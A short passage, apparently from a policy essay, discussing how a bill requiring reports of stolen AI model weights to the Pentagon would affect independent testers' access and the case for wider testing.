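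The information would go to the Pentagon, so the bill alone would not give independent testers access to it. Its rule on thefts could still help them. From a report of stolen weights, the owner would learn that *q* has risen sharply for at least one enemy, which strengthens the case for letting more people test the system. But Vincent's account of the bill mentions no requirement that the Pentagon order more testing after such a report.
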